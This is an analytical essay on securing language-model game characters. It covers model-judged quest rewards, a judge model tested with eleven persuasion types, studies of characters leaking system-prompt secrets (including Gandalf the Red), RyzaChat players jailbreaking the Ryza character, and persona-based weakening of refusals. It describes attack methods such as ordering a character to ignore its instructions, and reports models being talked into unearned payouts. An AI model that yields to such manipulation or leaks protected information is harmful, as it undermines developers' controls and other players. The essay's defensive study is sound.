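The remedy is to let the model propose an outcome and have ordinary code check it against the game state before the game grants anything. In an invented quest, for example, a boatman offers 50 coins for the return of a bronze bell he lost downstream.

In the version that relies on talk, the model reads the boatman's persona, the quest description and the conversation, and decides when the player has returned the bell. A player who never left the jetty writes that the boatman is now holding the bell. The model continues the story with a grateful boatman and returns the value "quest complete", and the code pays 50 coins even though the bell is still in the river. Another player retrieves the bell and brings it back, but phrases the offer so oddly that the boatman keeps chatting about the weather and the player gets nothing.

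In the checked version, the model works out what the player is trying to do and returns a proposal that this player wants to hand over the bell. The code then checks that the quest is open for this player, that the bell is in their inventory, and that the game has not already paid them for it. If all three checks pass, the code removes the bell, adds the coins and closes the quest in a single operation, so that a repeated message cannot trigger another payment. The amount comes from the quest's data, never from the model. Epic's structured outputs would allow either version.

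The boatman should speak only after the code has checked whether the player handed over the bell. If the model writes his thanks first and the check then fails, the player hears that the job is done but gets no coins. So the code passes the result to the model, which has the boatman either thank the player or remark that the player's hands are empty. This may take another call to the model, though a studio could avoid it by using a pre-written line for the refusal.

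The player on the jetty can still talk the model into proposing a handover, but the code will reject each proposal because the player has no bell. This check doesn't help the player with the odd phrasing, because the code cannot approve a proposal that the model never makes. A "hand over bell" button beside the chat box would solve that problem.

This depends on what the game records. If the boatman wants the player to have fished out the bell personally, the code needs a record of who picked it up, because a player could otherwise buy one. Zhao Dali's reward depends on whether he has found hope rather than on an item, and code can't check that. But it can limit him to one small reward per player, however many times the player resets the chat.

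### A second model as referee

The tabletop-style adventure in *CriticaLLM* instead uses a judge model to check players' words before they reach the game-master model. The adventure follows simplified Dungeons & Dragons rules and has three rooms, with a boss in the last one. The judge receives each action a player types, along with the state of the game, a description of the room and what the character can see. It answers a set of questions about the action and labels it valid or invalid. Valid actions go on to the game master, and invalid ones go back to the player with a reason. Ordinary code keeps the map as a grid, rolls the dice and attaches notes to individual squares, so the game can keep track of lasting changes such as broken objects.

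Separating the two jobs helps because the judge doesn't have to keep a story going. A game master has to keep the story moving and build on what players say, which is how Lie Buxi ended up with made-up brothers.

The researchers tried to influence the judge with eleven kinds of persuasion, including pleading, flattery, jokes, false claims about the rules and text that imitated the system's own data format. They wrote ten prompts of each kind and ran each prompt 20 times on each of four models, for a total of 2,200 attempts per model. The judge refused most of the time. Persuasion succeeded least often with Gemma 2, which has nine billion parameters, and much more often with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion, so a larger model is not necessarily harder to persuade.

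Nine experienced tabletop players also tried the complete game, and their answers are less reassuring. All nine had at least one action rejected. Six thought the rejections were more or less legitimate, but six also said the checks were easy, or fairly easy, to get around. The researchers still regard the judge as robust, but they tested it with prompts fixed in advance, whereas a player can read the reason for a refusal and try something else. Nine volunteers are a small group, but their play was closer to how the public would use the game than the fixed prompts were. All four models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so a current one might do better.

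The judge also made mistakes with players who weren't trying to get around its limits. It stopped a female character from exploring the dungeon alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do the same. It told another player that arrows cannot hit ghosts, although in a fantasy game that depends on the game's rules, not on physics.

Code could check some of the forbidden actions in the persuasion test without a model, such as opening a chest from two squares away. The software stores the positions of the character and the chest, so it can calculate the distance between them, and flattery can't change the result. *CriticaLLM* improves on a judge that sees only the conversation, because its judge also receives the game state. But that judge still reads the player's argument and can be swayed by it. A model is more useful for questions that code can't settle, such as whether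 a thief could plausibly distract a guard by singing.

### When persuasion is the game

A designer could check so much in code that the chat would work like a dialogue tree and improve only the small talk, which some developers and players would see as a loss. Fortune (2024) quotes Michael Yichao, a cofounder of the studio behind *Retail Mage*, who wants generative AI to make game worlds "more able to meet players at their creativity". De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, praises the hilarious conversations players can have with the characters. One player quoted by PCGamesN thought the combat was poor and enjoyed the conversations most, including one where they planned an advertising strategy for a woodcutter.

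Everstone's own quests support their point. The hint for Li Laizuo is to pose as a leader of his order, so deceiving him is the intended solution. Lying to a character therefore can't by itself make something an exploit.

A more useful question is what the player's words should be able to change. A character's mood, opinions and willingness to help can reasonably depend on talk. A player who tells the boatman that the bell is on its way might get a cup of tea, or even an advance of five coins, if the designer has allowed for convincing lies and set the price accordingly. But what the player says should not change where the bell is. Tabletop games already work this way, since players say what their characters attempt and the game master decides what happens. Proximis decided what happened as well, and the software accepted it.

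Game8's advice for befriending Chu Yuan, who goes along with her friends' outings although she would rather play the zither, mixes sincere persuasion with a shortcut. In the sample conversation, the player first encourages her, then narrates that she has changed her ways, that a week has passed and that she is happy. She jumps to Revered. Encouragement is the intended way to complete the quest, and the narration is the shortcut. A studio can leave this shortcut alone because it only makes the player miss some of the conversation. If Chu Yuan handed out tradable items or points on a ranked ladder, the same shortcut would disadvantage other players, and the studio would have to close it and cancel the gains. Banning people for using it would be harder to justify, since the studio gave them a text box and invited them to be persuasive.

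## Two experiments on whether a character can keep a secret

The code in the boatman's quest can block a coin payout whatever the model writes, but code can't protect a secret in a character's system prompt in the same way, because the secret is part of the model's input for every reply and may appear in any of them. Two studies from 2025 measured how often models reveal such secrets. One sent 30 messages to a single game character, and the other collected almost 280,000 messages from people playing a password game.

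### Thirty messages to a nobleman

*Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (Shiomi, Lian and colleagues, Hiroshima University, 2025) tested a character named John, a nobleman in a medieval town who once belonged to a secret organisation, the Shadow Council. His system prompt states this and forbids him to reveal it to the player's character under any circumstances. The researchers wrote 30 messages of three kinds: direct questions, friendly appeals for trust, and orders to ignore his instructions. A program sent each message separately, so John had no memory of the earlier ones. The model, with 3.8 billion parameters, was small enough to run on an ordinary desktop processor. The researchers labelled each reply by hand as a leak or safe, and counted three leaks.

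Three in 30 is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. With p as the observed share, n as the number of messages and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.1 and n = 30, the formula gives a range of about 3.5% to 25.6%. This range understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats the messages as a random sample of what players would say, but the researchers chose them.

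The three replies are also weak examples of leaks, because John never says in them that he was a member of the Council. In one, he says he seeks the Council's knowledge for the good of all. In another, he accuses the player of having belonged to it, apparently because the model confused the two speakers. In the third, he says he has heard whispers about how far its influence reaches. If only a clear confession counts, the result is 0 in 30, with a Wilson interval of 0 to about 11%.

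A mystery writer might still count two of the replies as leaks. In both, John named the Council when the player had not mentioned it, so a player who had never heard of it would have learned the name from him. Whether that spoils anything depends on the plot, so a test like this needs to define a leak before anyone reads the replies.

A larger model would be less likely than this small one to mix up who is speaking, but it might also be persuaded by a complicated argument that this one could not follow. In *CriticaLLM*, the larger judge was easier to persuade than the smaller one. The experiment also tested only single turns, which probably makes John look safer than he is. A real player who heard him mention the Council would ask about it next, and the experiment did not test how he would answer.

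### From one message to many

Suppose that each message has a 10% chance of extracting the secret, regardless of the results of earlier messages. John then keeps his secret through 20 messages with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the player succeeds about 88% of the time. Using the ends of the Wilson interval instead of 10% gives a range of about 51% to 99.7%.

The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. Suppose half of a game's characters give in to 20% of messages and the other half never give in. The average is still 10% per message, but after 20 messages players have gotten the secret from only about 49% of the characters, because repeated attempts work only on the weaker half.

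Prompt-injection tests on AI assistants show a similar gap, in that repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 3.1% for a single attempt and 20% within 15, compared with about 38% if attempts were independent.

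A player who learns from each reply could instead succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later messages would be stronger than the first. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that near-copies, varied attempts and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve. The 88% figure is therefore a useful warning against judging a character by one message, but it does not predict how John would perform.

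*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that labelling errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Anyone who repeated the Hiroshima test over long conversations would therefore need a much stricter definition of a leak.

### A password game with thousands of attackers

*Gandalf*, the web game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, avoids most of that problem. Players advance only by entering the correct password, so nobody has to judge whether a hint counts. They can also read each reply and try again, as they would in a live game. The security company Lakera runs it, and more than a million people have played since May 2023.

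*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a special version of the game that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. About 15,400 players sent 279,675 messages. The software randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general assistant, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. Each player faced six levels. The first had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to keep the password secret. The next three came in random order. One added a check for certain words, one added a second model that looked for leaks, and one replaced the short instruction with a long one. The last level combined these defences.

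These are the results for GPT-4 as a general assistant, with the share of harmless requests that each defence blocked:

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Messages per successful attacker | Ordinary requests blocked | Borderline requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 | – | – |
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word check | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Second model | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
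| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Combined | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Only players who had already beaten the other levels reached the combined defence, which may be why it looks weaker than the long instruction alone. Those who succeeded needed about 87 messages on average. A test with 30 single messages would miss most such successes.

The table does not reliably show which type of defence is best. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the second model, and they warn against using the results to rank the defences. For roughly the first three weeks, a bug also put a wrong password into the long instruction beside the right one. They believe this made little difference but did not investigate it.

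### Counting the honest player

A defence that blocks every message keeps every secret and ruins the product. Pfister and colleagues therefore score a defence with a formula that includes honest users:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Q is the share of attackers who fail, and R is the share of honest sessions that the defence never blocks. The developer chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much honest users count. If λ is 0, only security matters, so blocking everything gets a perfect score; if λ is 1, having no defence scores best.

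One possible rule uses the three middle defences and blocks a message if any of them flags it. In the researchers' reconstruction, this rule stopped 87% of attacks and let through 62% of borderline requests, which gives a score of about 0.75 under the formula with λ at 0.5. Blocking only when all three flag the message lets through 99% of those requests but stops just 15% of attacks, for a score of 0.57. The best rule the researchers found lies between these two and scores 0.79.

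The result depends heavily on what honest users ask. The researchers took 1,000 ordinary requests from a public collection and wrote 60 borderline ones that look like attacks, such as a question about protecting passwords or a plan for a treasure hunt. The combined defence on GPT-4 blocked about 2% of the ordinary requests and 26% of the borderline ones.

A mystery game is closer to the second set. Its honest players are supposed to press a suspect about the secret, bluff and look for slips, so a filter that treats curiosity as an attack would block much of the game. The formula separates attackers from users, but in a mystery game the same player may be both within one session.

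A defence can make replies worse without blocking them. With the long instruction, GPT-4's typical reply to a harmless request was about 15% shorter than with no defence. The instruction's repeated warnings also seem to have made GPT-4 more likely to use the password, so an honest player could come across it by accident. It appeared in 5% of replies to harmless requests, usually as an ordinary word in a sentence, against 1.8% with no defence.

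### Narrow roles, extra layers and closed conversations

Narrower applications were harder to attack overall. With GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels against the general assistant, 1.37 against the wizard chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. This is encouraging for game characters, since a persona usually gives them a narrow subject. But with all three models, players facing the long instruction failed less often against the wizard chatbot than against the general assistant. This may be because fewer players got past the wizard chatbot's early levels, and those who did were more skilled. The researchers measured the effect on honest users only for the general assistant, so the results don't show how many reasonable questions the narrower applications turned away.

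The case for layers is stronger, because the defences missed different attacks. All three middle defences caught the same attack only 14.5% of the time, and each caught some that the other two missed. The paper reports that 2.9% of players beat the last level with the general assistant, 6.3% with the summariser and 6.4% with the wizard chatbot. But its appendix reports that attackers failed in 58% to 100% of sessions at that level, depending on the application and the model, which implies a much higher success rate in some cases. The lower success rates match the number of players who won divided by the number who had beaten all three middle levels, so they probably count people who never attempted the last level as failures.

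The third strategy is to remember suspicious messages and close the conversation after several. When the researchers applied it to the combined defence, closing the session after three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that no individual defence had caught, because most of the players behind them were flagged at least three times before they found the message that worked. Epic's Vader works on the same principle when he abandons a squad.

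Honest players can also trigger these flags. If each borderline question has a 26.3% chance of being flagged and the flags are independent, a player who asks ten of them has about a 51% chance of at least three flags. At the 1.9% rate for ordinary requests, the chance is below 0.1%. A shop assistant could use this rule with little disruption to honest customers, but a murder mystery game would be unplayable if the suspect left the room after three pointed questions.

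### Newer models keep more secrets

The models in both experiments are now old. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) played a similar game against 363 models available in October 2026. An AI agent guided by a researcher tried to get each model to reveal a code in its system prompt. It succeeded with 296, failed with 50 and could not properly test the other 17.

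GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 all leaked the secret. So did Qwen3-8B, which developers can run on a player's own machine, and several models tuned for role-play. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were among those that did not. The best models of late 2026 are therefore much better at keeping a secret than the ones that *Gandalf* tested, but studios often choose smaller models for their speed and price.

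A single successful attempt counted as a leak, so the figure does not measure how often each model would fail. The code was also a random string with no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to reveal something that looked like a bank password. If a model never revealed the code, that shows only that these attempts failed. Willison (2026) made the same point about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant had failed, noting that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

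Refusing to answer may not be enough to protect a secret either. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) studied models that refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. Software trained to find traces of the number in the models' harmless answers still recovered at least part of it.

### Keeping the secret outside the prompt

Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to store secrets in system prompts. The game could keep John's membership in its own data and tell the model only what he is willing to say, which is that he has heard rumours about the Council and that he spent those years abroad. If the player then finds a letter with his seal on it, the code adds the truth to John's prompt, and he can confess in his own words. Before that, no message can extract his membership from the model, because the model has never received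 it.

The model could still guess the secret, because secretive noblemen in stories often belong to secret societies. John might also agree that he belongs to one if the player keeps suggesting it. So, as with the boatman's bell, the game should mark the secret as discovered only when the player has found the letter.

For a password, ordinary code can compare what the player types with the stored word, so the model never needs to be given that word. The code and the word should be on a server if anything valuable depends on them, since people read Vader's prohibitions directly from Fortnite's files. In a game where several players talk to John, the code must also keep a separate prompt and history for each player. Otherwise the first player to find the letter would unlock the confession for everybody.

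### A suspect who does not know what he did

This design causes a problem in a detective story, where the suspect has to lie about something definite. If the model has no information about where John was on the night of the murder, it may put him at an inn in one reply and at home in the next. The player will mistake this error for a clue.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a better model would not solve the problem. Suppose a model has to choose a secret word itself and remembers only the visible conversation. At some point, two words still fit everything said so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The correct answer depends on which word the model chose, but the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in each. It cannot be reliably right in both without a private record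 of its choice.

A writer can supply that record by putting the lie in the prompt and leaving out the truth. In the prompt, John spent the night at the inn, ate alone and dislikes talking about it. The model can repeat this consistently without being told about the murder. But the writer has to anticipate the important questions, and a suspect with a prepared story may sound evasive when the player asks about something else.

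Rahmati and Zhao (2026) tested a version of this design in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*. Thirty-three people played two versions of a detective game, interrogating a kidnapping suspect, Adrian Gale, for 20 minutes in each. Both versions used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first, a single model had the whole story in its prompt. Ten players got a full confession, often by inventing evidence or posing as someone on his side.

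In the second version, the game stored the story as a tree of facts and lies, most of which became available only after the player had uncovered earlier ones. One model chose the available item that best fitted the player's question, another turned it into dialogue, and a third checked whether the reply had conveyed it. The game marked the item as revealed only if the reply passed this check. The confession was a pre-written scene at the end of the fourth phase. No player extracted it early, but none reached it through normal play either. The most successful player found three contradictions in the suspect's story, and nine players found none, so the experiment does not show that 20 minutes was enough time to reach the confession.

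In the first version, Gale knew the truth but lied badly. Serious errors appeared in 17.8% of his replies, and more than half of these errors were invented alibis that no evidence in the game could disprove. With the tree, the rate fell to 6.3%, but conversation became less natural. Players' most common complaint about the second version was that Gale volunteered clues for no apparent reason, because the model had to work in the chosen fact even when it was barely related to the question.

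A studio could also give the truth to a separate model, which would check each finished reply for contradictions before the player hears it, while the speaking model would still be given only the cover story. This adds delay and a second model that can make mistakes, and it may be more protection than a single-player mystery needs. A player who bullies John into confessing on the first evening spoils only their own story, and the game can still require them to find the letter before the case closes.

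## RyzaChat, and whether playing a role weakens a model's refusals

A character from an established series can do wider damage than a suspect who confesses too early and spoils one player's mystery, because people who have never played the new game will recognise her in a screenshot. SpiralAI, a Tokyo start-up, had this problem within two days of releasing a phone game whose heroine speaks through a language model. It first reminded players of the terms of service, and a month later announced tighter technical limits.

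### A game played by talking

*Atelier Ryza* is a Koei Tecmo role-playing series about a young alchemist, Reisalin "Ryza" Stout. SpiralAI licensed her for RyzaChat, which came out in Japan on 25 August 2026. ASCII.jp's *フリーシナリオ型のAIチャット形式RPG『RyzaChat:AIライザと創るあなただけのひと夏の夢物語』が日本国内でサービス開始！* describes a game with no fixed story, in which the player explores, gathers materials, mixes them and fights by talking to Ryza. One mode moves the adventure forward, and another is for idle chat. The conversation also changes the game state, as items the player obtains while talking go into an inventory. The first quest is to collect materials for a boat, which opens the rest of the map.

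Others besides SpiralAI had a stake in what Ryza said. Artists made her images by hand under the supervision of the illustrator Toridamono, and her original voice actress recorded new material for the synthetic voice. They and the rights holder receive royalties. SpiralAI built the language model by further training a public one on all the scripts and setting notes of the original games, so Ryza's manner came partly from this training and not only from a system prompt.

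### What SpiralAI objected to

SpiralAI published its warning on 27 August. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the company had confirmed cases of players wording their messages to force replies that the game would normally restrict, including out-of-character, explicit and harmful ones. SpiralAI called this prompt injection, but in the narrower sense of the terms it was jailbreaking, because the players typed their messages into the box meant for them.

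SpiralAI also objected that people had extracted character art and voice clips from the game's files and used them in their own content. Others were spreading pictures and videos of Ryza that the company had not made and suspected were AI-generated. *「ライザAI」、配信開始2日で不正利用を警告* (梅林, 2026), a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia, adds that some players were posting their attempts to make Ryza use vulgar language and others were using her for things unrelated to the game.

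SpiralAI invoked Article 8, Section 1 of its terms against the forced replies. Zotomayor describes this section as a ban on infringing intellectual property through acts such as bypassing technical restrictions or using generated messages for obscene purposes. The company treated the file extraction as reverse engineering, which the terms also forbid. It asked players to stop and said it would act on serious, malicious cases together with what the English report calls "the relevant authorities". The Japanese phrase that 梅林 reports, 関係各所, more vaguely means "the parties concerned", which could include the police, Koei Tecmo or a social network.

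A second statement, on 29 September, described the technical side (Kaneko, 2026, *『ライザのアトリエ』チャットAIアプリ『RyzaChat:AI』、入力内容にも制限導入へ*). Multiplayer.it's *Troppo porno* explains that a "Game Master" model breaks down each message and removes unsuitable words before passing the rest to the model that plays Ryza. That model is instructed to avoid subjects foreign to her or her world. A further check deletes unsuitable expressions from her replies, and the software keeps unsuitable material out of her memory.

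That last measure is sensible, because a single lapse left in the history makes another more likely. But players still got past the layers, two of which check for unsuitable words and so have the same weakness as Vader's word filter in Fortnite.

SpiralAI therefore planned to restrict the subjects players could raise, starting with a model update in October. *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs* (Zotomayor, 2026) quotes the company's aim as protecting "the integrity of the character and series". SpiralAI was also considering a limit on message length. A short limit would make it harder to set up a misleading scene in one message, but players could still spread the scene over several. It would also annoy players who write Ryza long, affectionate letters.

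### What terms can reach and filters cannot

Three of SpiralAI's complaints concern things that happened outside the conversation. No filter on Ryza's replies can stop someone from copying a voice clip from the game's files, making a picture of her with another program, or editing a screenshot so that she appears to say something obscene. The terms let the company close the account of a player who does any of these things. The company can also ask websites to take down material already in circulation. Multiplayer.it reports that SpiralAI had begun doing this with faked screenshots, which is a milder step than the August warning suggested.

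Terms can also take account of a player's purpose. A filter receives the same sentence whether the player is curious, drunk or collecting material to humiliate the voice actress, but a person deciding whether to close an account can look at what the player did with the reply. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, bans "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the company's models from 12 November 2026 but exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and testing. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, however, the policy is enforced mainly through a technical measure, the model's ability to end the conversation.

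That reliance on software is understandable, because terms cannot stop a player from sending a message. They work afterwards, against people whom the company can identify and who have something to lose. An anonymous player with a free account has very little to lose, and someone who only reposts a clip may never have accepted the terms. A technical limit applies to everyone at once, including innocent people, who have no chance to explain themselves.

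Article 8 depends partly on the technical limits, since a player can't get around a restriction that doesn't exist. A player who defeats the Game Master's word removal has plausibly circumvented a restriction. It is much less clear that a player has done so by persuading Ryza to drop an instruction written in plain language, because persuading Ryza is how one plays the game. A company that wants to rely on such a clause would be wise to tell players what the restrictions are.

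### AI Dungeon and the cost of checking

Enforcing either kind of rule accurately may require someone to read what players wrote, and players of an earlier game, AI Dungeon, reacted badly to that. AI Dungeon, made by the start-up Latitude, was a text adventure in which a model continued the story after whatever the player typed. Latitude rented the model, GPT-3, from OpenAI. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reported that a monitoring system had found players causing the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

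Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021, and many players protested. Some complained that mentioning an eight-year-old laptop set off a warning. Others objected to Latitude's plan to have people review flagged stories, because reviewers would read private fiction that was explicit but involved only adults.

OpenAI's demand was right and justified some false positives. But the two complaints conflict. A filter that reacts to an age will flag the laptop, and the surest way to correct that mistake is to have a person read the passage, which the second group of players wanted to prevent. Latitude could have reduced the conflict by showing reviewers only a sentence or two around the flagged words, though reviewers might then have misjudged passages that depend on the rest of the story.

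SpiralAI has the same choice to make. ASCII.jp reports that the company promises not to train its model on players' conversations, but that doesn't settle whether staff may read them when investigating a breach. Records would also help SpiralAI show that a screenshot was fake, which Epic could not do for Vader if it kept no transcripts. Unlike Latitude, SpiralAI runs its own model, so no supplier can give it the kind of ultimatum Latitude received, though Koei Tecmo, which owns the character, presumably can.

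### Why a role might loosen a model

SpiralAI's trouble raises the more general question of whether playing a character makes a model refuse less reliably. There is good reason to suspect that it does, because if a model's input introduces a pirate, the likely continuation is what a pirate would say, including much that a helpful assistant would not.

Refusing can also break character. Developers commonly teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with a polite assistant's refusals. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, usually a stock apology. A pirate wouldn't start that way, so the instruction to stay in character makes those words less likely, and without them the rest of the refusal may not follow.

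Attack studies have found that some persona framings lower refusal rates. Something similar happens in consumer products. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* describes a test in which Meta's Muse declined to impersonate a real performer in an intimate scene, then played a fictional character who was recognisably her.

A character can still refuse a request while staying in its role. A pirate can laugh at the request or threaten to throw the player overboard. Elena, the Minecraft character, stayed in her story when she refused to discuss the world outside it. A developer can write such refusals into the persona, so that the model can decline without breaking character. This should be easier for Ryza than for Vader, because refusing a cruel request fits her kindness but not his contempt.

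### Models that play villains badly

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models play villains less well than heroes, which suggests that a role doesn't simply replace a model's training. The study sorted fictional characters into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The test set had 200 characters at each level, drawn from 325 scenes. Each model received a character's profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

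Other language models then marked every inconsistency with the character's traits, from 1 for a minor one to 5 for a severe one. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of all these marks, M is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has two faults, marked 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

Averaged over all the models, paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty starts with selfishness rather than outright malice. The total drop of 0.59 is moderate. A minor fault lowers the score by half a point, so the drop equals little more than one extra minor fault per character.

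Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they say teaches models to be honest and helpful and so makes deceit hard to perform. Some of their results fit this explanation well. Hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains received some of the heaviest penalties. In a scene between two scheming monarchs, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats at each other, while GLM-4.6, which played villains best overall, had them probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.81 from flawed heroes to villains, compared with an average drop of 0.52.

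Other results fit this explanation less well. Models in general lost most at the step from flawed heroes to egoists, and there Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 lost more than either Claude model. The trait "loyal" also drew heavier penalties than "manipulative" at every level where both occurred. Nobody trains models to avoid loyalty, so part of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps the need to keep track of whom a character is loyal to. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training, which the study did not do.

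Even if safety training is why a model plays a villain poorly, the poor performance isn't necessarily safe. The study measured fidelity to the character, not refusals. A model that can't portray a subtle liar and makes him scream abuse instead is less faithful to the character, and in Fortnite it would also have produced a more embarrassing clip. Still, the results count against the idea that a persona switches off what the model learned before. Some of the helpful assistant's behavior apparently remains when the model plays a villain, though how much would remain against a determined player is a separate question.

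### Training a kind character into the model

Pang and colleagues tried to use role-play as a defence. They had a large model invent a person who was honest, kind, polite and good at almost everything, then answer hundreds of questions as that person. The questions came from two personality questionnaires and a survey of social values. The large model also rewrote these questions as everyday situations, such as whether someone would feel comfortable at a new neighbour's gathering. The researchers added 240 harmful requests that the character refuses for reasons of conscience, and trained smaller models on all of it. The character's description never appears in the training data, so the smaller models have to learn the role from the answers.

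For comparison, they trained the same models on a collection of about the same size that paired the same 240 harmful requests with ordinary refusals and replaced the personality material with general conversations. The table gives the average share of harmful requests and jailbreak attempts that succeeded over five test sets. Its last two columns show how often each model fully answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

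| Model | Attacks succeeding: no added training | Ordinary refusals | Safe role | Harmless requests answered: ordinary refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
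| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The safe role clearly improved safety on three of the six models. It made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-3B, and ordinary refusals worked slightly better than the role on the two "Instruct" models, which already had safety training. This matters to a studio, which would normally start from an Instruct model.

Usefulness improved more consistently, with five of the six models answering more harmless requests with the safe role than with ordinary refusals. Rewriting the questionnaires as everyday situations seems to have been important for this, since Gemma2-2B answered only 9.6% of the harmless requests in full without those situations. Even with them, most of the models failed to answer about half or more of the harmless requests. It would be hard to use such a model for a character like a mystery suspect, who has to talk about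 poison at length.

Pang and colleagues also forced each reply to begin with agreement, so the model couldn't open with an apology. On Llama3.1-8B, 42.6% of harmful requests succeeded after ordinary refusal training, compared with 16.5% after safe-role training. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, safe-role training did worse, with 28.6% succeeding compared with 17.2% after ordinary refusal training. Players of a game that runs on a server normally can't write the start of a character's reply, but someone running the model on their own machine can.

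The researchers also gave LRC-4B the kind person's description as a system prompt, without any training. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% when they trained the model to play the role. That training also included the 240 refusals. Ordinary refusal training alone brought the figure to 22.2%, so most of the trained model's advantage over the prompt probably comes from the refusals rather than the role.

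### Whose role is it?

A role can weaken a model's refusals, but a well-chosen one can strengthen them somewhat. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from treating two situations as one. In a typical persona attack, the user invents a character whose purpose is to get around the rules, whereas in a game the developer supplies the character and usually wants her to have good reasons for declining. Evidence from persona attacks is therefore a poor guide to how Ryza behaves when a player hasn't tried to change who she is.

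However, a role assigned by the developer doesn't stop players from giving the character another one. A user has to get an ordinary assistant to accept a story before using that story to change its behavior. Ryza is in a story from the first line, and her game invites players to decide what happens next, so a player who wants her to act differently needs only to continue the story in that direction. Her model was trained on her scripts and still gave replies that SpiralAI had tried to prevent. It learned from the scripts how Ryza talks about boats and alchemy, but they probably don't show her answering a stranger who keeps trying to get her to say something obscene. A developer who wants good refusals in her voice would have to write some.

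On the present evidence, a kind persona is a useful first layer but doesn't replace safety training or a check on the reply. The safe-role study used models of two to eight billion parameters and did not add a second character on top of the trained one, so it doesn't show whether the kind persona would persist when the model also plays a character such as Darth Vader. A studio can easily test its own product by sending the same few hundred improper requests to the model with and without the character's persona. If the model refuses noticeably less often in character, the persona needs rewriting before launch.

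### Changing someone players are fond of

Rewriting a character after launch affects players who did nothing wrong. SpiralAI's October plan combined new limits on conversation with an update to the model, so a player who had spent September chatting to Ryza about harmless topics such as mushrooms might find her different afterwards. The player in *Bounded Autonomy* who called a character "my child" would have minded such a change. Ryza's players may mind sooner, because many of them already knew her from the earlier games.

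PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* describes how users reacted when companies changed or retired their chatbots. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model, but more than 22,000 people signed a petition to bring it back, and some described the loss as grief. In 2023, users of the companion app Replika said their partners had been "lobotomized" after the app stopped offering erotic role-play. In 404 Media's *lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like*, a user said the same about characters on Character.AI after the company replaced several of its models.

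A petition is weak evidence about the typical user, because people who grieve for a chatbot are much more likely to post about it than people who didn't notice the change. But bad updates don't fully explain the complaints. PC Gamer suggests that one user may have found GPT-4o's replacement "abusive" because OpenAI had made its models more willing to challenge unhealthy attachment, so a change meant to protect users may have hurt this one. This is harder for games, since a studio wants players to grow fond of its characters but also has to decide when that fondness has gone too far.

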